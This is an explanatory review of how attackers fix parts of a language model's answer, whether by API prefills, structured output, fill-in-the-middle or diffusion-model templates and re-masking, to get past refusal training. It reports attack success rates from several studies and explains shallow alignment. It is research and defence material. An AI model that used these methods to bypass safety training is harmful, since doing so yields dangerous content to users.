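# Whether language models still refuse when an attacker fixes parts of their answer

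## Background: refusal training and two ways of generating text

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers also train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, with a short apology. The training examples normally show complete answers. In use, however, someone else can sometimes write part of the answer, such as its opening words or a sentence in the middle, and leave the model to write the rest. The question is whether a model that learned to refuse from complete answers still refuses when someone else has fixed part of its answer.

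How a model generates text determines which parts of its answer an attacker can fix. Nearly all leading systems write from left to right. A newer and much smaller family, masked diffusion language models, starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Most are research models, though a few companies sell products of this kind.

### Writing from left to right

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. A left-to-right model (also called autoregressive) takes the prompt, x, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the answer. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the second. The probability of a whole answer y with L tokens is therefore a product:

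p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Each factor in the formula depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, regardless of who wrote those tokens. If a person writes the first five tokens of the answer, the model computes the sixth factor exactly as it would if it had generated those five itself. Fixed tokens are tokens that someone other than the model has set and that the model cannot change. A prefill is a run of fixed tokens at the very start of the answer. In an ordinary left-to-right model, text fixed later in the answer does not affect what the model writes before it.

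### How models learn to refuse

Refusal training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions or decline them. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers. For harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal. Training raises the probability of each token in an answer, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens.

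Other methods work from comparisons. For a request x, people or another model mark one answer, y⁺, as better than another, y⁻; where the request is harmful, y⁺ would typically be the refusal. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, set out the two usual ways of using such pairs. The older way first trains a reward model r, which gives each answer a score, by minimising

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

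where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. Reinforcement learning comes next: the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chat model towards answers with high scores. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps it close to a frozen copy of itself from before this stage.

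Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the frozen copy. DPO minimises

−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

which makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the frozen copy, and the rejected one less so. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, describe reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO as the widely adopted methods for making models safer.

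In all of these formulas, y is an entire answer. The supervised example is a refusal from its first token, the reward model scores finished answers, and DPO compares two finished answers. In their usual form, none of these methods includes an example where the model switches to a refusal after someone else has written a harmful opening to its answer.

### Writing by filling in blanks

The recipe for a masked diffusion model (here simply a diffusion model) is easiest to follow in LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained. For each training text the procedure draws a number t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a blank with probability t, independently of the others. Some texts thus lose almost nothing and others almost everything. The network then predicts all the blanks at once, and it can use the visible text on both sides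 of each. The loss counts only the blanks:

loss = −(1/t) · Σ log p(yᵢ | visible text), summed over the blank positions i

The factor 1/t makes up for the smaller number of blanks when t is small.

For example, a harmless prompt might ask where the cat sleeps, with the answer "The cat sleeps on the old red sofa", which has eight tokens if each word counts as one. If t comes out at 0.5 and four words are hidden, the answer becomes "The □ sleeps on □ old □ □". If the network gives the four missing words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5, their product is 0.05. The negative natural logarithm of 0.05 is about 3, and the factor 1/t doubles it to a loss of about 6. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss.

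To teach LLaDA to follow instructions, Nie and colleagues repeated the procedure on pairs of a prompt and an answer, with blanks only in the answer. A diffusion model therefore trains on partly filled answers, but the visible words come from the same answer as the hidden ones. When that answer is a refusal, the model learns to fill in the missing words from the rest of the refusal.

Generation reverses this process. The developer chooses the answer's length and the number of denoising steps, and the model starts with only blanks. In each step, it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and turns the rest back into blanks. The predictions it keeps become committed tokens, which it does not normally change again. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Positions* that the order in which tokens are generated can therefore differ from their order in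 the answer, whereas in a left-to-right model the two are the same.

With eight tokens and four steps, the model commits two tokens per step. The order in this table is invented, but the counts follow from LLaDA's schedule.

| Step | Blanks to predict | Predictions turned back into blanks | Answer after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | □ cat sleeps □ □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | The cat sleeps □ □ □ □ sofa |
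| 3 | 4 | 2 | The cat sleeps on the □ □ sofa |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | The cat sleeps on the old red sofa |

Suppose a person writes "roof" into the eighth position before the first step. The loop treats that word like a committed token and leaves it unchanged. All the other predictions take it into account from the start, including those for words before it in the sentence, so the finished sentence will probably describe a cat on a roof. This is called infilling, which means writing missing text to fit what comes before and after it. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as starting from a mixture of fixed text and blanks, which the ordinary denoising loop then fills in. Infilling needs no special mode or extra training.

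The choice of which predictions to keep is called the decoding order. In theory this choice should be random, but Nie and colleagues often keep the predictions to which the model gives the highest probability. They also divide the answer into blocks and complete them one at a time from left to right. Dream, another diffusion model, can rank positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's guesses are, and fill the most certain ones first.

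The order can matter a great deal. On a test of school mathematics, LLaDA's instruction-tuned version solved 72.0% of the problems when it chose at random which predictions to keep, 12.9% when it kept the most confident predictions across the whole answer, and 73.8% when it applied the same confidence rule inside blocks of 32 tokens. The low score comes from the fine-tuning data, in which Nie and colleagues had padded short answers with many end-of-answer markers. The model is very confident about these markers and, without blocks, fills the answer with them. Results on refusals may well depend on such settings too.

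### The diffusion models in the experiments

Four research models recur in the experiments on diffusion models.

LLaDA-8B-Instruct has 8 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning.

LLaDA-1.5 is the same model after Zhu and colleagues trained it further with DPO on 350,000 preference pairs. DPO needs the probability of a whole answer, which a diffusion model cannot compute exactly, so they estimated it from eight random maskings of each answer. Little of the preference data concerned safety. The categories with a stated percentage, such as creative writing and mathematics, make up about 98% of the pairs, which leaves roughly 7,000 for "safety and other tasks" combined.

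Unlike LLaDA, Dream-7B began as a left-to-right model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and retrained it on 580 billion tokens to fill in blanks. They then fine-tuned it on 1.8 million pairs, again with blanks only in the answer. Comparing LLaDA with Dream can hint at whether a weakness comes from diffusion itself or from one model's history, although the two also differ in their data.

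MMaDA handles images as well as text. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) made it by further training LLaDA-8B-Instruct on general text, images, instructions and reasoning problems. They name no safety data among their sources, so any refusals MMaDA gives probably come from LLaDA.

Jeung and colleagues point out that exactly how LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream learned to refuse is not public, so researchers can measure how these models behave but cannot trace a failure to particular training examples. The models are also no longer the newest. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion models up to 100 billion parameters, and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced a stronger 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA.

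### Benchmarks, judges and the attack success rate

To test refusals, researchers send a model harmful requests, with or without an attack, and count how often it complies. Most take the requests from a public benchmark.

- AdvBench is an older collection of harmful instructions on which several later benchmarks draw.
- *HarmBench* (2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text and 110 that involve images as well, and its categories include copyright violations and requests that come with a context.
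- *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful behaviours, some of them from AdvBench and HarmBench, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that each has a benign counterpart, which helps to detect models that refuse too much.
- StrongREJECT, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), consists of detailed forbidden questions whose answers someone can check against facts.
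- ClearHarm collects requests that are meant to be harmful on any reading, so that compliance is never a defensible interpretation.

A judge then decides whether each output is harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of requests whose output it judges harmful. The crudest judge is a keyword rule, which looks for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Other judges are models trained to classify outputs, or general chat models given written instructions. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, the judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. Wen and colleagues report both a keyword rate and an evaluator's rate, along with a harm score from 1 to 5 that the chat model GPT-4o assigns.

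These judges' labels differ from human labels by varying amounts. In JailbreakBench's own test on 300 examples, three experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The keyword-type rule matched the experts on only 56.0% of the examples, HarmBench's classifier on 78.3% and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 on 87.7%. A judge's accuracy can also vary with the data. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the HarmBench classifier was 82.0% accurate in one setting and 90.0% in another. The StrongREJECT study found that earlier automated judges significantly overstated the success of attacks, partly because an attack that gets past the refusal often makes the model less capable, so it complies but gives a useless answer.

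The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, and two judges each miss 5% of the harmful answers. If the first judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers and the second wrongly flags 25%, the measured rates for the same outputs would be 14% and 32%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human labels and also concluded that the choice of evaluator is an important source of variation.

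The requests also differ between studies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists how harm is defined, how attacks are constructed and which models are chosen among the differences between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, using the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B as judge, found that LLaDA-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.29% of StrongREJECT requests without any attack. Jeung and colleagues report 14.6% for plain requests to the same model. Both figures may be correct, but they are not directly comparable. Comparisons within a single study, where only the fixed text changes, are much more reliable.

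Partly fixed answers are also harder to judge. A judge that reads the attacker's fixed text together with the model's additions may rate the output harmful because of words the model didn't write. If the model has only a few short gaps to fill, it may have no room for a stock refusal, and a keyword rule then counts even nonsense in the gaps as a success.

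## Who can fix output tokens, and by what means

People who use a chatbot through its website can usually write only their own messages. To fix part of the answer, someone needs developer access to the model, a copy of the model, or a product that fills gaps in text. All three have ordinary uses, and they differ in which parts of the output the user can fix.

### Prefill through an API

An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's program send requests to a model on a company's servers. A request to a chat model is a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". Normally the last message is the user's, and the model writes the next one. The developer can prefill the answer by ending the list with an unfinished assistant message, which the model then continues. The developer controls the wording and length of this opening.

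Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to recommend prefills for skipping introductory remarks, enforcing formats such as JSON (a standard notation for data) and keeping a character consistent in role play. *Prefix Use Cases*, by the French AI company Mistral, also describes using them to control the language of the reply. If a model keeps slipping into the user's language when the developer wants French, the developer can fix an opening in French. A prefill of a few words can also replace a longer instruction, which saves tokens.

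One of Mistral's examples uses a prefill to make a model safer. A user tries to override the developer's safety instructions and asks for an insult. The developer fixes the start of the answer as a promise to respond carefully, which comes after the hostile message and directly before the model's own words. Mistral reports that this makes the instructions much harder to break, but it gives only one demonstration and no success rate. Mistral also notes on the same page that a prefill can make a model answer where it would normally refuse, and anyone with the developer's access can write such a prefill.

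### Which services accept prefills

OpenAI has kept prefill out of its API for safety reasons. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a staff member wrote that prefill would be very useful for prompt engineering but gets around some of the company's safety training. Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave the same reason in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum and suggested that Anthropic disable the feature too. Customers like prefill, so every provider that keeps it pressures the others to offer it. Someone evidently from Anthropic replied that one reason for keeping it was that the company thought its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen for harmful content, were robust to prefills.

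Anthropic has since withdrawn prefill. Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it on February 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that the change applies from the Claude 4.6 models on, and that a request ending with a prefilled message now returns an error. Anthropic explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. It lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as one of the uses, and says Claude is now much better at refusing appropriately. Anthropic therefore acknowledges that developers used prefills to change whether Claude refused, but it does not give this as a reason for withdrawing the feature.

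Prefill is also awkward for models that reason at length before they answer, because the provider has to decide whether the forced text goes before the reasoning, after it or in its place. Anthropic's older guide excluded prefills when extended thinking was on. SiliconFlow, which hosts other developers' models, accepts prefills for Qwen3 models only when reasoning is off and does not accept them for the DeepSeek R1 series.

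Before Anthropic withdrew prefilling, developers could resume an interrupted answer by prefilling the part that already existed. Anthropic now tells them to quote the end of that part in the user's message and ask the model to continue. Because the quoted text is part of the prompt, the model writes its new answer from the first token and can still open with a refusal. The withdrawal covers only the last message, so developers can still insert assistant messages earlier in the conversation, including ones that Claude never wrote.

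The best evidence for several other services is a 2026 test by Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro, who sent prefills to 11 models through four providers. The table combines his results with the providers' own statements.

| Service | Models | Does it accept a prefill? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | GPT-4o generation | No | Staff statements |
| Anthropic API | Claude 4.6 and later | No | Documentation |
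| Anthropic API | Earlier Claude models still on offer | Yes | Documentation |
| Amazon Bedrock | DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | No | Do's test |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | Do's test |
| Google Vertex AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Do's test |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Request goes through; effect unclear | Do's test |
| Mistral API | Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small in the examples | Yes | Documentation |
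| SiliconFlow | Models with reasoning off | Yes | Documentation |

The Azure result may not show that an attacker can fix output tokens. A server can accept a final assistant message but treat it as a finished turn, after which the model starts a new message. The forced text is then part of the conversation, and the model's answer contains no fixed tokens. Do's GPT-4o example suggests this happened, because the forced text opens a JSON object and the model's output opens a second object instead of continuing the first. Do also cites the same forum thread for OpenAI's own API, so OpenAI's statement is the only evidence for that row. The Google rows concern older models and may not describe what Google accepts for its newest ones.

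The number of Anthropic models that accept prefills is shrinking as the company replaces old ones. It announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and it warned in its October notes on Claude Haiku 5.5 that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 can now fail.

### Running open weights

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and use their own software to assemble the text it continues, without any company checking the request. Do points out that Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three programs for serving such models, do not restrict the order of messages by default. Amazon Bedrock rejected Do's prefills for Llama-3.1-8B, but a person who runs the same model at home can fix any opening for its answer.

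Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that companies that keep their weights private typically rely on defences outside the model, whereas open-weight models have to depend mainly on safeguards learned in training.

Refusals after a prefill matter even for open models, though anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Retraining takes data, computing power and some skill, while a prefill takes one line of text. Companies also host open models for customers who lack the hardware to run or retrain them. Huawei Cloud, for instance, documents prefills for DeepSeek-V3.2 and gives the first line of a sorting function as an example. DeepSeek itself has offered prefill as a trial feature, according to Apidog's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, a copy of the company's guide.

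### Structured output

Structured output can force tokens anywhere in an answer, whereas a prefill fixes only the opening. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields the answer must have and the values each may take. Anthropic (2025) promises that responses will always match the schema. Programs that extract data from images or pass a model's output to other software need this guarantee, because a single formatting error can stop them.

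The usual method works during generation. Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. Before the model writes each token, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token v is

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over all tokens u in A

Suppose a shop sorts its messages with a schema that allows only "delivery" or "payment" as the topic. For a message about a lost umbrella, the model might give "delivery" a probability of 0.02, "payment" 0.03 and all other words together 0.95. The software rescales the two allowed probabilities to sum to 1, so they become 0.4 and 0.6. The shop's program then receives a valid label, although the model had put nearly all its probability on other words. Where the schema allows only one token, such as the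 colon after a field's name, that token's probability becomes 1, so the software has in effect fixed it.

The same arithmetic applies to a refusal. The model can still refuse in a free-text field, but a schema that allows only listed values excludes a refusal, however probable it was, unless the developer has listed a value for declining. This follows from how the method works and is not a measured refusal rate. In one group of Do's tests, the prefill began a JSON object, but no grammar controlled the rest of the answer.

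A provider can avoid the problem by reporting refusals outside the text. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 runs safety classifiers, and a request they decline comes back with a separate "refusal" status.

According to the same guide, Claude Fable 5 let developers force an answer's form in another way, by requiring the model to call a particular tool. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes for other software to carry out, such as a search. Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer requires one, as it does for a prefill. Anthropic tells developers to ask for the tool in the prompt instead and to let the schema control the call's contents if the model makes one. The model can then also answer in ordinary text, which leaves room for a refusal.

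### What a left-to-right model cannot take into account

Bayes' rule shows what a left-to-right model misses by ignoring text fixed later in its answer. Suppose that software will force the token c at position j, and the model is now writing an earlier token, yᵢ. A model that took the later token into account would use

p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, y_j = c) = p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) · p(y_j = c | x, y₁, …, yᵢ) / p(y_j = c | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

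The model already computes the first factor. The fraction corrects it by favouring words that make the later token more likely. Ordinary generation omits this correction, and computing it exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text between the two positions.

In an invented example, a model has to fill the blank in "The cat sleeps on the □ roof", where a person has fixed the last word. Based only on the words before the blank, the model gives "soft" a probability of 0.8 and "tiled" 0.2. The probability that "roof" comes next is 0.01 after "soft" and 0.6 after "tiled", so "soft roof" has a probability of 0.008 and "tiled roof" 0.12. A model that used the fixed word would therefore choose "tiled" about 94% of the time. A left-to-right model chooses the adjective without using the fixed word, so it writes "soft" 80% of the time.

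A harmful phrase fixed at the end of a left-to-right model's answer cannot make the model more likely to comply earlier in the answer. The phrase can affect the text the model generates before it only if someone also puts the phrase, or a description of it, ahead of that text, for example in the prompt.

### Code models that fill in the middle

Fill-in-the-middle training makes this rearrangement a habit of the model. The developer cuts each training document at two random points into a prefix P, a middle M and a suffix S. Special markers show where each part begins. The developer then moves the middle to the end, so that the order becomes P, S, M, and trains the model in the usual way to predict each next token. The sentence "The cat sleeps on the old red sofa" might become "The cat sleeps on", then "sofa", then "the old red". In use, the software supplies the first two parts, the model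 writes the third, and the software puts it back in its place:

p(M | P, S) = p(m₁ | P, S) · p(m₂ | P, S, m₁) · …

The model still writes from left to right, but every factor now depends on the text on both sides of the gap.

Code editors use fill-in-the-middle (FIM) completion for autocomplete because a programmer's cursor is usually in the middle of a file, and the completion has to fit the code above and below it. Mistral's *Fim Endpoints* describes a service in which the company's Codestral models fill in the text between a prompt and an optional suffix. DeepSeek's *FIM Completion API (Beta)* describes a service that works the same way and supports two models, deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro.

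Users of these services control all the text around the gap and set a maximum length for it. The model generates the text in the gap and can stop before the limit, so it could in principle refuse. But the request differs greatly from the chats in which models learn to refuse. It is raw text with no user's question to decline, and an apology in the middle of a program would break the code. The same model would therefore probably refuse less often here than in a chat. Refusal rates from chat benchmarks can't test this, because those benchmarks ask for whole answers.

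Providers can also intervene from outside the model. DeepSeek lists a content filter as one reason a completion may end, meaning that its filters flagged some of the content and left it out.

### Text between the blanks of a diffusion model

A diffusion model conditions on both sides without any rearrangement, and it can fill many gaps at once. Whoever runs it writes the starting row of text and blanks, and so decides which words are fixed, where they stand and how many blanks lie between them. Wen and colleagues express this as a product. Let 𝓜 be the set of blank positions and q the row of text and blanks. The probability of a completed text y is then

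P(y | q) = ∏ P(y_t | q without position t), over t in 𝓜 × ∏ δ(y_t = q_t), over t outside 𝓜

The symbol δ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so any text that changes a fixed token has probability zero. The first product treats the blanks as independent of one another, which is accurate only if the model fills them all in a single denoising step.

A fill-in-the-middle model could write a full sentence of refusal into its gap, but a diffusion model must fill a set number of blanks, so a gap with four blanks gets exactly four tokens. Wen and colleagues build their template attacks on this kind of control over the gap's length.

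Ordinary uses need the same control. A writer who dislikes one sentence can blank it out and have the model write a new one that fits the text on both sides. A developer can fix the field names in a JSON record and leave the values blank. To extract information from a document, a user can place a form with blanks after it and let the model fill in names and dates. A grammar can also guarantee the structure of such a form in a left-to-right model, but each value then depends only on the text before it.

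A person who runs an open diffusion model such as LLaDA or Dream can also change the text between denoising steps. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) distinguishes attacks that only set the input from attacks that alter the intermediate states of generation. Singh's attack lets the model run normally for 16 of 64 steps, then turns the first 20 positions of the answer back into blanks, even where the model has already committed words of refusal. It writes a short compliant opening into those positions before generation resumes. This breaks the rule that committed tokens stay fixed, and it requires control over the generation loop, which open weights provide.

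### Commercial diffusion models

Inception Labs, which sells diffusion models under the name Mercury, documents much narrower access. One of the models, Mercury Edit 2, completes code. Inception Labs' *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion* describes a request with one field for the text before the gap and an optional field for the text after it. The model returns up to 512 tokens by default and 8,192 at most. In Inception Labs' example, a factorial function breaks off in its last line and is followed by code that calls it, and the model supplies the missing expression. Inception Labs' *Create a code edit completion* describes a second service, which rewrites a marked region of a file based on the surrounding code.

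The fill-in-the-middle service allows one gap per request, with fixed text on either side. Users cannot alternate fixed phrases and blanks the way they can with LLaDA, even though the underlying model is also a diffusion model. The tokens an attacker can fix therefore depend on the request format as well as the kind of model.

Mercury 2 is the company's general reasoning model. According to Singh, it also went on sale through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services in February 2026. The analyst firm Verdantix lists tool use and structured output among the model's features. Singh also reports that a setting called "diffusing" streams the model's intermediate states to the user during generation, and treats this as a sign that commercial services could expose users to attacks on those states. A user who watches these states may learn at which step words of refusal appear. But Singh's attack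 also requires the user to send altered text back before the next step, and the setting, as Singh describes it, only sends states out.

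## Why refusal training leaves partly filled answers uncovered

Refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely when the model starts with a blank answer, but it doesn't limit how likely the same answer becomes once part of it is filled in. Probability theory explains this gap, and measurements on both kinds of model show that refusal training mostly changes the start of an answer.

### What the training objective constrains

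Yamabe and Sakuma (2026), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, set out the problem for diffusion models. Let q be a harmful request, r a harmful answer to it and r₀ an answer that is still all blanks. They describe ordinary safety training as an attempt to minimise p(r | q, r₀), the probability of reaching r from the blank start. Now let r_t be a partly filled answer that already contains compliant tokens from r. Yamabe and Sakuma state, informally, that

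p(r | q, r_t) > p(r | q, r₀)

Training pushes down the right-hand side. The left-hand side is larger and need not fall with it.

In a left-to-right model, the product rule shows how the two can come apart. Split a harmful answer into its opening, a, and the rest, b:

p(a, b | q) = p(a | q) · p(b | q, a)

Suppose that before refusal training, a model begins its answers to harmful requests compliantly 60% of the time, and 90% of those openings lead to a harmful answer, so it gives harmful answers 54% of the time. Training can reduce this to 0.9% by cutting compliant openings to 1%, even if 90% of those openings still lead to a harmful answer. When an attacker prefills a compliant opening, the model completes the harmful answer 90% of the time, as it did before training.

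To test the inequality, Yamabe and Sakuma took harmful answers from a model without safety training and had LLaDA-8B-Instruct generate its own 128-token answers in 128 steps. At the first step, they fixed one token from the harmful answer at a random position, in place of the model's own prediction. On JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as judge, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 21%. Across three repeated runs, it averaged 17.3% with one fixed token and 44.0% with four.

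More training from a blank start helped only partly in one experiment. As a control, Yamabe and Sakuma trained LLaDA further with reinforcement learning, always starting from a fully blank answer. Attack success fell from 44.0% to 22.0% with four fixed tokens and from 88.7% to 76.7% with 16. Such training can therefore lower the left-hand side of the inequality.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control on a left-to-right model. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on more complete refusals, then fixed 25 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer as its opening. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the attack succeeded 75% to 84% of the time. They also let the answer begin with a refusal, cut it off at a random point and added the harmful tokens there. This attack succeeded 77% to 86% of the time, so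 a refusal at the start gave no protection against harmful text fixed after it. In the same test, the judge rated under 6% of outputs harmful for a model they had trained to return to its refusal, so the fixed text alone did not cause the harmful ratings.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a single phrase can matter. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and complies with 2%. A certain phrase has a probability of 0.05 in its compliant answers and 0.0001 in its refusals. If someone fixes that phrase, the probability of compliance becomes

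(0.02 · 0.05) / (0.02 · 0.05 + 0.98 · 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

The phrase is 500 times as likely in a compliant answer as in a refusal, so it multiplies the odds of compliance by 500, from about 1:49 to about 10:1.

To keep compliance below 10% after the phrase, a developer can change either of two numbers by a factor of about ninety.

| Compliance from a blank start | Probability of the phrase in refusals | Compliance after the phrase |
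|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 2% | 1% | 9% |

The second row requires a model that complies with only one in 5,000 harmful requests, a rate too low for an ordinary benchmark to confirm. A model that complies 0.1% of the time would probably also refuse all 100 requests in a test, yet the phrase would raise its compliance to 33%. The third row requires refusals that contain the phrase, meaning answers that start to comply and then refuse. Recovery training, a remedy described in later sections, supplies such examples.

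Making compliance rarer also fails if the attacker can fix more text. In the second row, another phrase with the same ratio of 500, independent of the first within each kind of answer, would raise compliance from 9% to 98%. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general result of this form. They write the model's distribution as a mixture,

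P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one and α the weight of the bad one. Text that is more typical of P₋ shifts weight towards it. If the two components differ by at least a minimum amount per sentence, then for any α above zero some prompt makes the model behave like P₋. A smaller α only means that the prompt may have to be longer. Their theorem concerns prompts, but a left-to-right model conditions on fixed answer tokens in the same way.

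### Where real models depart from the example

For a prefill in a left-to-right model, Bayes' rule holds exactly, because the model assigns one consistent probability to every complete answer. But the rule only relates these probabilities to one another. How often the phrase appears in refusals depends on what the model does after a compliant opening, and ordinary refusal training includes few or no examples of that. A real network also need not behave like a mixture of two fixed kinds of answer. After an odd phrase, it may write nonsense or something harmless that is not a refusal.

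In a diffusion model, even Bayes' rule may hold only approximately. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, explains why with two blanks that the model can fill in either order. A consistent model gives any pair of words the same product of probabilities in both orders. Suppose the blanks in "The cat sleeps on the □ □ sofa" become "old red". Filling "old" first might give 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.20, and filling "red" first 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15. No single joint distribution can produce both numbers. Kim proves that an ideally trained model would have no such mismatch, and lists incomplete coverage of masking contexts among its causes. Partly filled harmful answers to requests that the model should refuse are contexts that training covers incompletely. *DUEL* (2026) also points out that the same trained network produces a different distribution for each rule about which blanks to fill first. The 91% in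 the example is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for LLaDA or Dream.

Yamabe and Sakuma also measured how fixing one word in the middle of LLaDA's answer to one harmful request changed the probability of a refusal. They added up the probabilities of nine common refusal phrases. Words that signal the next part of an answer lowered the total sharply. Words that named the harm did not consistently do so, probably because refusals often name what they decline to help with. This fits the example, in which a phrase lowers the probability of a refusal only if it is rarer in refusals than in compliant answers, however harmful it sounds.

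Some unrelated words, such as "mountain", also lowered the total probability of refusal phrases. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that such words are rare in refusals, so they take the model outside the refusals it trained on. Position may also matter, because many refusals are short and any ordinary word in the middle of a long answer could be evidence that the answer is not a refusal. The test covered only one request, and a lower probability of refusal phrases does not show that the model would comply.

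### Why random masking does not close the gap

Random masking does not necessarily protect a diffusion model from this problem, even though it leaves visible words at every position and in every proportion. In the examples that Nie and colleagues used to fine-tune LLaDA, those words always came from the answer that the model had to restore.

The refusal "I am sorry but I cannot help with that" has nine tokens if each word counts as one. Random masking can hide any combination of them, as in "I □ sorry □ □ cannot □ with □", which gives 512 possible patterns. In every pattern, the visible words come from the refusal and the correct completion is the rest of it. None contains a fragment of a harmful answer surrounded by blanks that the model should fill with a refusal.

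The rest of the training data, by contrast, gives the model a great deal of practice in continuing whatever text is already there. When the visible words come from a recipe or a repair guide, the correct completion is the rest of the recipe or guide. An attacker's partly filled answer combines a request the model should refuse with text it has been trained to continue, and the standard examples don't show whether to refuse or continue.

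Preference training is a partial exception. If the rejected answer in a DPO pair is harmful, a diffusion model trains on randomly masked copies of it. Some harmful tokens remain visible in these copies, and training makes the model less likely to fill in the others. This discourages the harmful completion but doesn't provide a refusal to replace it. The effect is also evidently unreliable. When Jeung and colleagues applied the method to a safety dataset, the success rate of forced openings fell from 69.6% to 9.0% on LLaDA but only from 67.7% to 57.3% on LLaDA-1.5.

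### Shallow alignment in left-to-right models

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the weakness its usual name, shallow alignment, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The term refers to safety training that changes the base model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of an answer.

To measure it, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. If P comes from the safety-trained model and Q from its base model, then

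D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that does not. If the trained model assigns the refusal token a probability of 0.98 and the base model assigns it 0.30, the divergence is about 1.09. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.50, it is about 0.001.

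Qi and colleagues paired the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed. At each token position in an answer, they gave both the trained model and its base model the instruction and the harmful text so far, then compared their predictions for the next token. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens than later on. After several tokens of a harmful answer, the trained model predicted the next one much as its base model did.

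The trained models also follow instructions and hold conversations, which the base models do not, so safety training may not account for all of the divergence. The low values later in the answer are more informative, because they mean that training of any kind changed the models little there.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues forced base models to begin their answers with a short refusal phrase. The results show why changing the opening of an answer is enough to pass ordinary tests.

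| Base model | Harmful answers with no forced opening | Harmful answers with a forced refusal opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4%, depending on the phrase |
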